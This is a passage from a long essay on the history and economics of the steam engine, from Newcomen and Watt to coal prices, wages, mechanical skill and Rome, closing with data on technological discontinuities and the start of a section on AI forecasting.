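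The ball was also very weak. In the comments on Howes's *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?*, Jason Crawford of The Roots of Progress cites an estimate that James Watt's later engine had 250,000 times the turning force. Howes considers the comparison unfair, because Hero may have meant the ball as a demonstration in an ancient debate about what causes wind. If so, the ball is not evidence that Hero's contemporaries overlooked an engine.

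### One stroke of Newcomen's engine

The engine hung from a large wooden beam that rocked like a seesaw. A chain at one end held a piston, which moved in an upright cylinder with an open top. The other end held a rod that worked a pump down in the mine. Ferguson, in *The Origins of the Steam Engine*, describes the cycle:

1. The pump rod is heavier than the piston, so it sinks and the piston rises. Steam from the boiler fills the cylinder beneath it.
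2. A valve shuts off the steam.
3. A jet of cold water sprays into the cylinder and condenses the steam, which leaves a partial vacuum.
4. The air above pushes the piston down, and the beam lifts the pump rod along with a load of water.
5. Steam enters again, the used water drains away, and the pump rod sinks for the next stroke.

A second rod hanging from the beam opened and closed the valves, so the engine could run by itself.

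The engine near Dudley Castle had a cylinder 21 inches across. According to *The Newcomen Engine*, it made 12 strokes a minute and raised 10 imperial gallons of water 153 feet with each one. Ferguson puts the length of the stroke at more than six feet. Taking it as six, the engine's power works out as follows:

- Area of the piston: π/4 × 21² = 346 square inches.
- Force of the air: at 14.7 pounds per square inch, the atmosphere presses on the piston with about 5,090 pounds.
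- Most work a stroke could do: with a perfect vacuum underneath, 5,090 pounds × 6 feet = about 30,500 foot-pounds.
- Work it did: 10 gallons of water weigh 100 pounds, and 100 pounds × 153 feet = 15,300 foot-pounds.
- Power: 12 strokes × 15,300 = 183,600 foot-pounds a minute. One horsepower is 33,000, so the engine delivered about 5.6 horsepower, or 4 kilowatts.

About half of the work the atmosphere could have done went into lifting water, which agrees with Ferguson's estimate that the effective vacuum was half an atmosphere. The University of Houston also gives the engine's power as about five and a half horsepower, less than a small motorcycle produces today.

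### The scientific route to the engine

The usual history of the engine is a chain of discoveries about air and empty space:

- In 1644, Evangelista Torricelli and Vincenzo Viviani found that mercury in an upturned tube always fell to the same height, whatever the size of the space above it. Torricelli reasoned that the weight of the atmosphere was holding it up.
- By 1654, Otto von Guericke was pumping the air out from under a piston so that the atmosphere would lift heavy weights. Guericke later reported lifting 1,200 kilograms.
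- In the 1660s and 1670s, Robert Boyle and Robert Hooke worked on better air pumps. Christiaan Huygens tried to drive the air out of a cylinder by exploding gunpowder in it, but residue built up inside.
- In 1690, Denis Papin published a design for a cylinder in which condensing steam made the vacuum under a piston. Papin cooled the cylinder from outside, which Ferguson suggests would have allowed only three or four strokes a minute.
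- In 1698, Thomas Savery patented a steam pump with no piston.
- In 1712, Newcomen's engine cooled the steam from inside and made 12 or more strokes a minute.

Kitsikopoulos argues that no one would have built the modern steam engine without the discovery of the vacuum. Ferguson calls the work from Galileo to Papin indispensable preparation for Newcomen's engine, and traces Newcomen's piston directly back to Guericke's through Papin and Huygens.

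No one knows whether Newcomen read any of it. He sold and perhaps made iron goods in Dartmouth, in southwest England, and left no account of where his ideas came from. Gardner, in *Raising water by fire*, notes that 18th-century writers thought Newcomen too uneducated to have developed the engine, although a local scholar may have taught him as a boy. The Swedish engineer Mårten Triewald attributed the invention to God and an accident. In Triewald's story, Newcomen was cooling an experimental cylinder with a jacket of cold water when some of the water leaked inside. The steam condensed so suddenly that the piston smashed through the bottom of the cylinder. Ferguson points out that even if this is true, Newcomen had to work out from the wreckage what had happened.

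### Whether the engine needed the science

Howes challenges this history, starting with a fountain design that the French engineer Salomon de Caus published in 1615. The fountain had four copper vessels partly full of water. During the day, the sun heated them and drove water up through a pipe. At night they cooled, and atmospheric pressure pushed more water up from a cistern below, through a valve that stopped it from falling back. Torricelli did not explain atmospheric pressure until almost 30 years later, and de Caus thought the water rose because nature does not allow a vacuum.

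Howes at first called the fountain a solar-powered steam engine, very much like Savery's, but describes it in *The origins of the steam engine* as running on heated air, as Philo's and Hero's devices did. Air cooling from 60°C to 20°C loses about 12 percent of its volume, while condensing steam loses more than 99.9 percent. So the fountain was a long way from an engine, though it shows that people could use atmospheric pressure without understanding it.

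Howes also found closer predecessors. In the late 1630s, the gunmaker Kaspar Kalthoff tried to raise water on a large scale at Vauxhall, near London, and William Petty did the same in 1649. In 1653, the French priest Jean François published what seems to be the same device. Steam filled a raised vessel and drove out the air, and as the steam cooled, water rose from below to take its place. Kalthoff's device is the best candidate for a steam pump that owed nothing to the new science, because if he was already condensing steam in the 1630s, he did so before Torricelli's experiment. But no one has found full details of his device, and François published nine years after the experiment.

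Savery's pump is stronger evidence for Howes's view, because it had no piston and so did not use the work of Guericke or Huygens. Ferguson, who thinks science was indispensable to Newcomen, also traces Savery's pump to a separate line of devices that includes de Caus's. Howes believes someone could eventually have developed a piston engine from Savery's pump.

Crawford is skeptical, and argues that the important date is when a machine could deliver enough force, cheaply enough, for many kinds of industrial work. Howes answers that by this standard the breakthrough was Watt's engine, since Newcomen's, like Savery's, mostly pumped water. Howes does not claim that science was unimportant, only that the engine may not have depended on the particular discoveries of Torricelli, Guericke, Huygens, Boyle and Papin. In the third part of the series, Howes (2022) explains the delay differently, arguing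 that people so rarely try to improve things that even an easy invention can go unmade for centuries.

The science may have helped inventors get around the limit on suction. In 1630, Giovanni Battista Baliani found that a large copper siphon would not carry water over a high point. Kalthoff and Petty ran into the same limit with their pumps. The atmosphere can support a column of water only about 34 feet high, because a column of that height presses down as hard as the air does, at 14.7 pounds per square inch. An inventor who thinks of suction as water rising to fill a gap has no obvious way past this limit, but one who knows that air has weight can let it press on a piston and use a beam to pass the force to a pump at any depth. Guericke had demonstrated by 1654 that air could push a piston.

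Newcomen's rule for choosing the size of a cylinder is further evidence that the science was useful. The lecturer John Desaguliers recorded the rule, and Rolt and Allen (1977) reprint it in *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen*. Newcomen squared the diameter in inches, treated the last digit as tens of pounds, and read the rest as hundredweights of 112 pounds. For the 21-inch cylinder at Dudley, 21² is 441, which gives 44 hundredweight and 10 pounds, or 4,938 pounds, within 3 percent of the modern figure for the force of the air. He then subtracted between a quarter and a third for friction and other losses. The rule assumed a barometer reading of 30 inches, so it used a measurement that began with Torricelli's experiment. However, Newcomen may have adopted the rule only after the first engine was running.

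Savery's pump probably did not need the new science, while Newcomen's engine probably benefited from it, because the piston came from people who were studying the vacuum. The evidence doesn't show that the engine could only have been invented this way. But no one clearly understood how heat becomes work until about 1860, almost 150 years after the Dudley engine started pumping.

### What metalworkers could and could not make

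Savery designed the pump for mines and called it the Miner's Friend. Pouring cold water over a vessel full of steam condensed the steam, and the suction drew water up from the mine. Fresh steam then pushed that water up a second pipe. Two vessels alternated, one filling while the other emptied.

Suction could raise the water only about 30 feet in practice, so the machinery had to stand deep in the mine, and steam pressure had to push the water the rest of the way. At a depth of 153 feet, as at Dudley, the remaining 123 feet would have required about 53 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, before any losses in the pipes. Metalworkers in 1698 could not make boilers and joints that held such pressure reliably. *A descriptive and historical account of hydraulic and other machines* (an early history of pumps) reports that steam melted the solder, that the engine had no safety valve,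 and that miners rejected it because they feared the boilers would explode.

The pump worked well where the lift was short. Owners used it to supply fountains and large houses, and later to raise water onto wheels that drove machinery. It was cheap to build, and at least five were still running in France in 1833. In *Sweet on Savery*, Howes notes that Savery wrote about how much force pistons lost to friction, which may be why his pump had none. Savery's patent was broad enough to cover Newcomen's engine too, and the two inventors sold their engines under it. According to APS's *July 2, 1698* (2018), Parliament had added 21 years to the patent's original 14, so it ran until 1733.

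Newcomen avoided the problem of high pressure. The safety valve on the boiler opened at about 1.5 pounds per square inch above the atmosphere, less than a thirtieth of what Savery's pump would have needed at Dudley. A boiler for such weak steam could be little more than a brewer's copper kettle with a lead dome. Builders sealed the joint between the steam pipe and the cylinder by wrapping it in canvas with white lead and oil, then in sheet lead, and tying it tightly with cord. These joints often failed as the cylinder moved, but leaks were not disastrous at such low pressure.

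The boilers still caused trouble. If the attendant let the water run low, the copper overheated and the seam joining it to the lead dome gave way. An engine at Austhorpe burned out four boilers in four years.

Newcomen also misunderstood what determines how much steam a boiler produces. According to Triewald, Newcomen and his assistant, John Calley, thought that a boiler holding more water would give more steam, so they built boilers tall and narrow. Output depends mainly on how much of the boiler's surface the fire heats. Watt later set a standard of four square feet of heated surface per cubic foot of cylinder, which would have required about 58 square feet for the Dudley engine. The bottom of its boiler had only about 15, and Triewald complained that the flames did not reach around the sides.

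Newcomen fitted the boiler with a float that held back the cold-water jet until enough steam had built up for another stroke. Rolt and Allen infer that the first engines paused for a long time between strokes. If the Dudley engine made only 6 strokes a minute instead of 12, it produced 2.8 horsepower, not 5.6.

### Watt's condenser and Wilkinson's boring machine

James Watt made instruments for the University of Glasgow, and in 1763 he agreed to repair a teaching model of a Newcomen engine. He realized that the engine wasted heat by condensing steam inside the cylinder. Cold water chilled the cylinder at every stroke, and the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal before it could fill the space. In 1765, Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot and the condenser cold.

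The New Atlantis' *The Most Useful Man Who Ever Lived* quotes Watt's recollection of two ways to get the water out of the condenser. It could drain through a pipe 35 or 36 feet long, or a pump could remove it along with any air. The pipe had to be that long because the atmosphere can hold up only 34 feet of water, the limit Baliani met in 1630, so it could not push water back up a longer pipe into the condenser. By Watt's time, an engineer could use the science of the 1640s as an everyday design rule.

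Watt patented the separate condenser in 1769 but did not complete a successful full-size engine until 1775. One obstacle was the cylinder. Newcomen's builders packed the edge of the piston and kept a layer of water on top to stop air from leaking past, so the cylinder did not have to be perfectly round. Watt could not use a water seal, because water leaking past the piston would cool the cylinder and waste the heat that the condenser was supposed to save. He closed the top of the cylinder and let steam press on the piston instead of cold air, so the piston had to fit closely all the way down.

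Existing boring machines could not cut a large cylinder that accurately. They held the cutter on the unsupported end of a long bar, so the cutter tended to follow the bumps and bends in the rough casting. The ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine around 1775 in which the bar passed through the cylinder and had a bearing at each end. Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was nowhere out by more than the thickness of an old shilling.

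Accurate boring and the separate condenser were complements. A rounder cylinder would have helped a Newcomen engine a little, but Watt's engine depended on it. But the dates do not prove that boring was the rate-limiting factor. Boulton's partnership with Watt and an extension of Watt's patent also came in 1775, and the money to keep working may have mattered as much as the boring machine.

### How much coal each engine burned

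The table gives rough efficiencies, meaning the share of the coal's energy that became useful work. The last column applies each efficiency to the Dudley engine's 5.6 horsepower, assuming a kilogram of coal holds 30 megajoules.

| Engine | Approximate efficiency | Coal burned per hour for 5.6 horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen engines | 0.5% | 100 kg |
| Newcomen engines as improved by John Smeaton, 1770s | 1% | 50 kg |
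| Watt's early engines with a separate condenser | 2% | 25 kg |

Savery's first pumps were probably no better than the early Newcomen engines, because cold water chilled the pumps' vessels in every cycle and hot steam then pressed directly on cool water.

The engineer Smeaton achieved the first doubling in the table without any new principle. He kept Newcomen's basic design and tested engines methodically to find the best proportions and operating conditions. The second doubling came mainly from Watt's separate condenser. Ferguson likewise concludes that Watt's engine used half as much fuel as the best Newcomen engines.

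Engines in daily use often performed worse than their design allowed. In *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, Kitsikopoulos (2017) compared 111 records of fuel use with the ideal rates that two experts of the time had calculated for engines of each size. For about 25 years after each of the two engine types appeared, its fuel use did not move consistently closer to the ideal. It then improved steadily, which Kitsikopoulos attributes to learning by doing. The engineers' skill is hard to separate from the engines' condition in such records, but both types had the same slow start.

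Older types of steam engine remained in use after more efficient ones appeared. Boulton and Watt supplied only about a third of the steam engines built between 1775 and 1800. Their engines used less fuel, but whether the saving was worth the price depended partly on the cost of coal. One English colliery ran a Newcomen engine from 1791 until 1918.

Watt's engine could do work that Newcomen's rarely could. According to Ridley's *How Innovation Works*, Papin had told the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz in 1698 that steam could do much more than raise water, and was thinking of boats. But Newcomen's engine pulled in only one direction, and Smeaton thought it impractical to make a steam engine turn a wheel through a crank. Watt built an engine in which steam drove the piston both ways. In 1783 he added linked rods that kept the piston moving in a straight line while the beam swung in an arc. Gearing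 turned the beam's motion into rotation, and from 1788 a governor, a pair of spinning balls linked to the steam valve, kept the speed steady.

These engines required far more accurate parts than Newcomen's. Ferguson argues that they pushed machine builders to work more precisely, which created a need for large, accurate machine tools. Soon afterward, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built engines that needed no condenser because they drove the piston with high-pressure steam, which had melted the solder on Savery's pump a century earlier.

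## Why workable inventions wait for fuel, skills, knowledge and demand

An early Newcomen engine wasted more than 99 percent of the energy in its coal, yet colliery owners on Tyneside competed to rent one. A working invention can be held back by a lack of cheap fuel, people who can build it, knowledge of how to improve it, or demand for the work it does. Economic historians disagree about which of these Britain had and other places lacked.

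### When an engine was cheaper than horses

Coal was cheapest at the mine, so a coal mine could afford to run an engine that burned a great deal of it. Devereaux argues in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* that an iron or gold mine would have done better to add more muscle power, because moving fuel overland was so expensive.

Britain had deep coal mines because it was short of wood. By Devereaux's figures, forest covered about 15 percent of England in 1000 and later as little as 5 percent. From the 16th century people turned to coal for heating and cooking, used up the seams near the surface and dug deeper, where the mines flooded. Letters and accounts that the historian Edward Hughes collected show this happening near Newcastle, where output in the manor of Whickham fell by 41 percent between 1696 and 1710. Owners knew of deeper seams closer to the river, but flooding had stopped every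 attempt to reach them.

In 1717, George Liddell, a partner in the Farnacres colliery, wrote to the holders of the engine patent. One of his pits took in about 80 hogsheads (roughly 19 tons) of water an hour, about 150 feet below the level where it could drain away. He could not afford enough horses to raise it. He offered to pay £150 a year for an engine and to buy the materials, which cost about £250 without the engine house and pipes.

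Liddell's figures allow a rough comparison:

- Work: raising 42,000 pounds of water 150 feet every hour takes 6.3 million foot-pounds, or 3.2 horsepower.
- Horses: if a horse delivers two-thirds of one horsepower and works eight hours a day, the pit needs 5 horses at a time and 15 in all.
- Coal: *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* reports that 15 engines at Newcastle in 1769 averaged 5.59 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal. With 84 pounds to the bushel, Liddell's engine would burn about 370 tons a year.
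- Price: Liddell's coal sold for 7 shillings and 6 pence a chaldron (about 2.65 tons), or roughly £0.14 a ton. Coal delivered to a mine elsewhere could cost about £1 a ton.

| Cost per year | At Farnacres | Where coal costs £1 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | £52 | £370 |
| Rent | £150 | £150 |
| Materials, spread over a 14-year lease | £18 | £18 |
| Total | £220 | £538 |
| Total divided by 15 horses | £15 | £36 |

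The engine is cheaper if keeping a horse costs more than the amount in the last row. The comparison leaves out the cost of the engine house, pipes, attendants and the machinery that the horses would have turned. Liddell had given up on horses but was willing to pay for an engine, so his horses probably cost more than £15 each.

The first engines were less efficient than those of 1769, which made little difference at a colliery but a great deal where coal was expensive. If Liddell's had burned twice as much coal, the break-even cost of a horse would have risen from £15 to £18 at Farnacres, but from £36 to £61 where coal cost £1 a ton.

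There were exceptions. Cornish tin and copper mines used engines even though coal was expensive there, and a London company used one to supply water. In 1783, a cotton mill near Manchester installed an engine that burned five tons of coal a day to pump water back up to its waterwheel.

Cheap fuel was not enough even on Tyneside. Liddell and his partners agreed in 1715 to rent an engine for another colliery, but both collieries were still idle in 1722. Liddell blamed the patent holders for the whole delay. They had haggled over whether he could move an engine to a richer mine, and had warned him that a 24-inch iron cylinder might take six months to get.

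Steam engines did not create the demand for coal. According to *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, they used only about a tenth of England's coal by 1800. The same essay cites work by Gregory Clark and David Jacks as the most sustained argument that coal mattered little to the Industrial Revolution.

### High wages and cheap coal

The best-known explanation based on prices comes from the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that high wages and cheap coal in Britain made it profitable to invent technologies that saved labor by using capital and fuel. Examples include the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, the steam engine, and the smelting of iron with coke.

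Suppose a machine costs £10 a year and saves 300 days of work. It pays only where a day's work costs more than 8 pence. Someone who lives where wages are 6 pence a day has no reason to spend years developing it, even if the idea is obvious. Once improvements cut the machine's cost to £5 a year, it pays wherever a day's work costs more than 4 pence, so it can spread to poorer countries. Allen's account therefore explains both why an invention was delayed and why other countries adopted it later.

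Historians have challenged the wage figures. Judy Stephenson found that many records of London builders' pay show what contractors charged customers, and that workers received perhaps 20 to 30 percent less. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners earned much less than Allen had assumed, which would have weakened the incentive to replace them with machines. Allen has published replies to both.

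High wages also need not mean expensive labor. If an English worker earns 50 percent more than a French one but gets 50 percent more done, the English employer pays the same for each piece of work and gains no more from a machine than a French employer would. In the 2020 version of *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly and colleagues find that French wages in the late 18th century were no lower than English ones after allowing for how much workers produced. In the 2023 version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda find that within England, industry grew where wages had been low.

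The finding about English counties is weaker evidence against Allen than it looks, because high wages across the country could have made a spinning machine worth inventing even if mill owners then put the machines in the counties with the lowest wages. The comparison with France is a more direct test, but it depends on how accurately we can measure what a French or English laborer produced in a day.

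Coal did little to power the early textile mills. Kelly and colleagues cite estimates that water supplied 70 percent of industrial power in Britain in 1800 and coal 20 percent, and that steam spun at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton. A waterwheel cost about a quarter as much to install per horsepower as a steam engine and needed no fuel. Coal overtook water only around 1830. Allen's argument about fuel therefore fits pumping and ironmaking much better than spinning.

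### Mechanics and explanations

Joel Mokyr, one of Kelly's co-authors, puts more weight on what people knew, and distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Craftspeople who know only the method can improve it by trial and error, but they cannot tell which changes are worth trying, so progress tends to run out. Theorists need good craftspeople to turn their ideas into working machines. Growth can continue when each group helps the other.

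In 2025, Mokyr received half of the Nobel prize in economics for identifying the conditions needed for sustained growth through technological progress. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of creative destruction, in which new products displace old ones.

Newcomen's belief that more water would give more steam shows how a wrong explanation can hinder an inventor. Watchmaking shows how explanation and craft can help each other. Scientists trying to build a clock that kept time at sea invented the balance spring, which made practical watches possible. England's watch industry then trained people to cut small, accurate gears, and textile manufacturers hired them to build machinery. A 1799 insurance policy valued a mill's power supply, its "millwright's work", at £350 and its machines, the "clockmaker's work", at £950.

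Kelly and colleagues tested how much such skills mattered across the 41 counties of England. They measured industrialization by the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. To measure mechanical skill, they used the 1851 census to find mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over, most of whom had been apprentices in the 1790s, and grouped them by county of birth.

Skill, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explain 70 percent of the variation in textile employment across counties. The estimates imply that the share of employment in textiles was about 21 percent larger in a county with 10 percent more mechanics, and about 88 percent larger in a county with 10 percent lower wages. Literacy, banks and distance from coal explain little of the variation.

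New mills might have attracted mechanics, rather than mechanics attracting mills. To check, Kelly and colleagues predicted skill from the fees for apprenticing a boy to a watchmaker in the mid-18th century, before the mills existed. They expected fees to be low where there were already many skilled metalworkers. The results did not change. They also found that skill and low wages explained little about the location of shoemaking, food processing, clothing and woodworking, where methods were hardly changing.

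This is good evidence that skill affected where textile machinery spread, but weaker evidence about why Britain industrialized first, because every county had the same government and similar access to books and inventors. A low apprenticeship fee could also reflect something else about a county that helped its mills.

In France, Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a sliding tool holder around 1750, some forty years before the British and American versions, and a Frenchman named Senot made a screw-cutting lathe shortly before Henry Maudslay made his in London. Neither machine led to further development in France. French engineers also had better theory, including a 1790 textbook on machines whose chapter on steam engines surpassed anything in English. But skilled mechanics were scarcer and more expensive than in England, and some English artisans moved to France for the pay.

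Newcomen depended on this kind of skill too. The lecturer John Desaguliers wrote that Newcomen had only an imperfect idea of how to make his pump valves until he worked near Birmingham and got help from its metalworkers. Kelly and colleagues think coal contributed to early industry mainly by helping people develop this skill. It provided cheap heat for forges and furnaces, and people who worked with them for generations learned things that no one had written down. French governments repeatedly paid for unsuccessful attempts to copy English steel.

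Other studies find similar patterns, but the causes are not always clear. Van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid find that medieval watermills and the craftsmen who built them helped determine the location of English industry for centuries. VoxEU's *human capital formation during first industrial revolution* reports that places with more steam engines per person had more highly skilled mechanical workers, but no better primary schooling. The engines may have created the demand for mechanics there.

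Explanations based on skills and on prices are compatible. An inventor needs both a reason to build a machine and someone able to make the parts, and the lack of either would look much the same in the record.

### When English productivity began to grow

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates when England became more productive, meaning it got more output from the same land, labor and capital.

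| Period | Productivity growth per decade | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% | – |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | about 350 years |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | about 140 years |

Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity, because plague could raise them by killing workers and leaving more land for each survivor. In the simplest version of the method,

log wage = constant + log productivity − 0.7 × log population

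Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the 0.7 from the Black Death by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s. If population halves and productivity stays the same, wages should rise by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 62 percent. If wages rise by more than that, productivity has grown.

Between 1300 and 1450, England's population fell by half and wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, wages stayed higher than before for any given population.

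The date when growth began is uncertain. In the simple version, 1600 is the most likely single date, but there is a 27 percent chance that growth began after 1680. Clark's earlier estimates show no improvement in productivity between the 15th and mid-19th centuries, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the disagreement to an error in one version of Clark's series. Their method assumes that wages reflect what workers produced, but the estimated growth rates would not change if builders always received the same fraction of what contractors charged.

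The timing of growth counts against the idea that it began with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power and is supposed to have made property safer. The simple version of the estimates puts growth at 3.2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810, so it did not jump after 1688. Growth also began more than a century before Newcomen's engine, so the engine could not have started it.

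Several explanations fit a start around 1600. Printing had made books much cheaper, and more people could read. Overseas trade was expanding, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Henry VIII had seized and sold the monasteries' land, and small farmers had gained firmer rights to theirs. Mokyr's explanation, a growing belief in improvement through knowledge, also fits reasonably well, but that belief has no exact starting date to test. Because these possible causes were all present within a few decades of one another, their timing cannot show which ones mattered.

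Allen's theory is about a later period and depends on growth in the 1600s having already raised wages. Bouscasse and colleagues think the theory helps explain how growth continued and why it took the direction it did. They estimate that output's dependence on land fell by almost half between 1760 and 1860. If they assume instead that land stayed as important as before, productivity appears to grow by 16 percent a decade after 1800, rather than 5 percent.

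Before coal, much of the energy people used came from land, as food for workers, fodder for animals and wood for fuel. Land was therefore a rate-limiting factor that better methods could only partly overcome. On these estimates, much of the acceleration during the Industrial Revolution came from removing that limit rather than from faster improvement.

### What Rome lacked

The Roman Empire had large cities, long-distance trade and centuries of relative peace, so it is a useful test of what else growth requires. Hero described his spinning steam ball under Roman rule, so interest in steam is not obviously what the empire lacked.

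Historians' views of the Roman economy have changed twice. In the early 20th century, Tenney Frank and Michael Rostovtzeff saw it as almost modern. Moses Finley argued in 1965 that the ancient world had made little technical progress, and in *The Ancient Economy* (1973) that status, law and slavery shaped its economy more than profit did. Archaeologists have since found large-scale trade in everyday goods and evidence of sophisticated accounting. They have also found that watermills, better olive presses and better metalworking spread across the empire. Romans drained deep mines in Spain with chains of waterwheels.

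Devereaux accepts this more favorable picture but denies that Rome was close to an industrial revolution. Romans produced more by specializing and trading over a larger area, but they still got nearly all their energy from muscle and plants. Devereaux compares this to improving a bicycle, which never turns it into a motorcycle. Some historians estimate the gains at about 25 percent of output, a figure Devereaux calls very speculative. The gains disappeared when the empire and its markets broke up.

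On this account, the Romans lacked each of the conditions that led to steam power in Britain. They burned some coal, but mostly wood and charcoal, so they had no deep coal mines to pump out. They lacked the three centuries of cannon-making that taught Europeans to make strong metal cylinders. They spun thread by hand with a weighted stick, and their looms were too slow to use much more thread. Even with the plans for Newcomen's engine, they would have struggled to build it and would have had nowhere to use it profitably.

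Metalworking is the weakest part of the argument that the Romans could not have built a Newcomen engine. The Tyneside letters show that buyers in 1718 could choose between an iron cylinder at about 4 pence a pound and one of "pot metal", a copper alloy, at 16 pence. Newcomen's boilers were copper and lead. Romans cast large objects in bronze, so poor ironworking would have made an engine expensive but not impossible. The lack of a coal mine to use it in is a stronger objection.

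Fuel explains less about textiles. Britain mechanized spinning largely with waterwheels, and Romans already used waterwheels to grind grain and saw stone. Rome also ruled much of Britain, including its coalfields, for more than 300 years. Something other than a lack of energy must have kept Romans from building spinning machines.

Slavery is one possible explanation, since cheap slaves would have given owners little reason to save labor. But owners had to buy and feed slaves, so labor was still a large cost, and slave owners in the American South eagerly adopted the cotton gin. Another version of the slavery argument is that free people looked down on manual work, so educated Romans seldom tried to improve it. Devereaux thinks wealthy Roman writers exaggerated their contempt for making money, but their contempt for manual work may have been more sincere.

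Rome also lacked many earlier inventions, including the spinning wheel, cast iron, the mechanical clock and the printing press. If Kelly and colleagues are right about watchmakers, the lack of clocks may have mattered as much as the lack of coal, because no Roman trade trained large numbers of people to make accurate gears. But this doesn't explain why the Romans did not invent these things. They already used screw presses for olives and grapes and could have printed on parchment, although without paper their books would have stayed expensive.

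Any list of what Rome lacked comes from comparing it with Britain, the first place to industrialize. Devereaux acknowledges that there may have been other routes to industrialization. Because Rome and Britain differed in so many ways and only Britain succeeded, the comparison can show that Rome lacked several complements at once, but not which of them it could have done without.

### Inventions that seem to have come late

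Even an invention that looks simple may depend on recent technology. In 1817, Karl Drais rode a two-wheeled wooden machine that he pushed along with his feet. The Roots of Progress argued roughly that a Roman cartwright could have built one, since wood and iron tires were ancient, until a reader pointed out that Drais reportedly used brass ball bearings. These were much newer and may have been essential to reduce friction. Pedals followed in the 1860s and the modern chain-driven design in the 1880s, so even after 1817 the bicycle took most of a century to become practical.

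The cotton gin is a stronger case because it mattered to a major industry. Eli Whitney's 1793 machine was made of simple parts and used wire teeth to pull cotton fibers through gaps too narrow for the seeds. But people already had roller gins that worked on some kinds of cotton, and demand for a machine that could clean the sticky-seeded American kind became strong only in the 1780s, when British mills began buying huge amounts of cotton. If the invention depended on that demand, the delay looks more like a decade than a thousand years.

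It is harder to explain why the flying shuttle, which let a weaver throw the thread across the loom by pulling a cord, appeared only in 1733. People had woven cloth for thousands of years, and the device is mostly wood and string. Faster weaving would have been less valuable while spinners could not make enough thread, but that shortage still existed in 1733.

To show that an invention was late, someone has to check all of its parts, materials and manufacturing steps, and its cost. Even then, The Roots of Progress considers it unsurprising for an invention to come a decade or more after a key technology, or two or three decades after a scientific discovery. Inventors have to hear about the advance, find money and run experiments, and they can fall ill or go bankrupt.

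Hindsight makes the gaps look larger, because once someone has demonstrated a solution, people forget how many wrong ones looked just as good beforehand. Rolt and Allen note that Desaguliers and Mårten Triewald, who both knew the early engines well, convinced themselves that they could have done better than Newcomen.

### Inventions that several people made at once

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They include calculus, by Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, and natural selection, by Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. If simple ideas often lay unused for centuries, two people should rarely have the same one at the same time. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions become almost inevitable once their ingredients exist in the culture.

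The list is good evidence that many ideas would soon have occurred to someone else if their inventor had missed them. It cannot show how many other ideas were delayed because no one thought of them, since those ideas left no record. Some pairs also turn out not to be independent inventions of the same thing, because one person had a working device and the other a sketch, or because both had read the same letter.

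A simple calculation shows that late and simultaneous inventions can both be common. Suppose each feasible idea occurs to one person per generation on average, purely by chance:

| People who have the idea in a generation | Share of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two or more | 26% |

If each idea occurs to an average of one person per generation, 42 percent of the ideas that anyone has in a generation occur to more than one person. But more than a third of all ideas occur to no one in that generation, and 5 percent have still occurred to no one after three generations. If few people are trying and the average falls to one person every ten generations, 90 percent of ideas occur to no one in a given generation, and simultaneous invention almost disappears. Anton Howes's view that people rarely try to improve things could therefore be right about the ancient world and wrong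 about the 19th century.

### How often technology jumps

When a missing complement arrives, performance might jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps to help judge whether AI could advance abruptly. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

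The researchers examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and judged whether each jump was a clear break from a well-established trend.

| Size of jump | Jumps | Trends with at least one | Events responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 | 63 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 | 29 |
| At least 100 years and a clear break | 14 | 12 | 10 |

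Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per pound of explosive. The 1858 telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in how fast messages crossed the Atlantic. Penicillin did not put American deaths from syphilis even ten years ahead of the trend, and Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead in the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day.

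The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend fitted to earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Where early records are sparse, a jump may also reflect missing data. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, probably because no one knows much about earlier gins.

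The 12 trends with a large, clear break are 32 percent of the total, but the share for technology in general is probably lower. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the project began with about 90 suggestions of cases that might contain a jump. People tended to suggest famous ones. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, used a looser standard and counted 12 of 50 technologies as having a "big" jump.

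Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height, 11 had a jump of at least 100 years, compared with none of the 6 that tracked how well a product did its job. A builder can get the world's tallest tower by spending more money, but making a machine do its job better usually requires improving several parts together.

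## What AI forecasters infer from the rise of humans

Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor only a few million years ago. Chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones, while humans have walked on the moon. People who forecast AI disagree about what this gap implies for machines. The inference they argue over has four steps:

1. Small biological changes separated humans from other apes.
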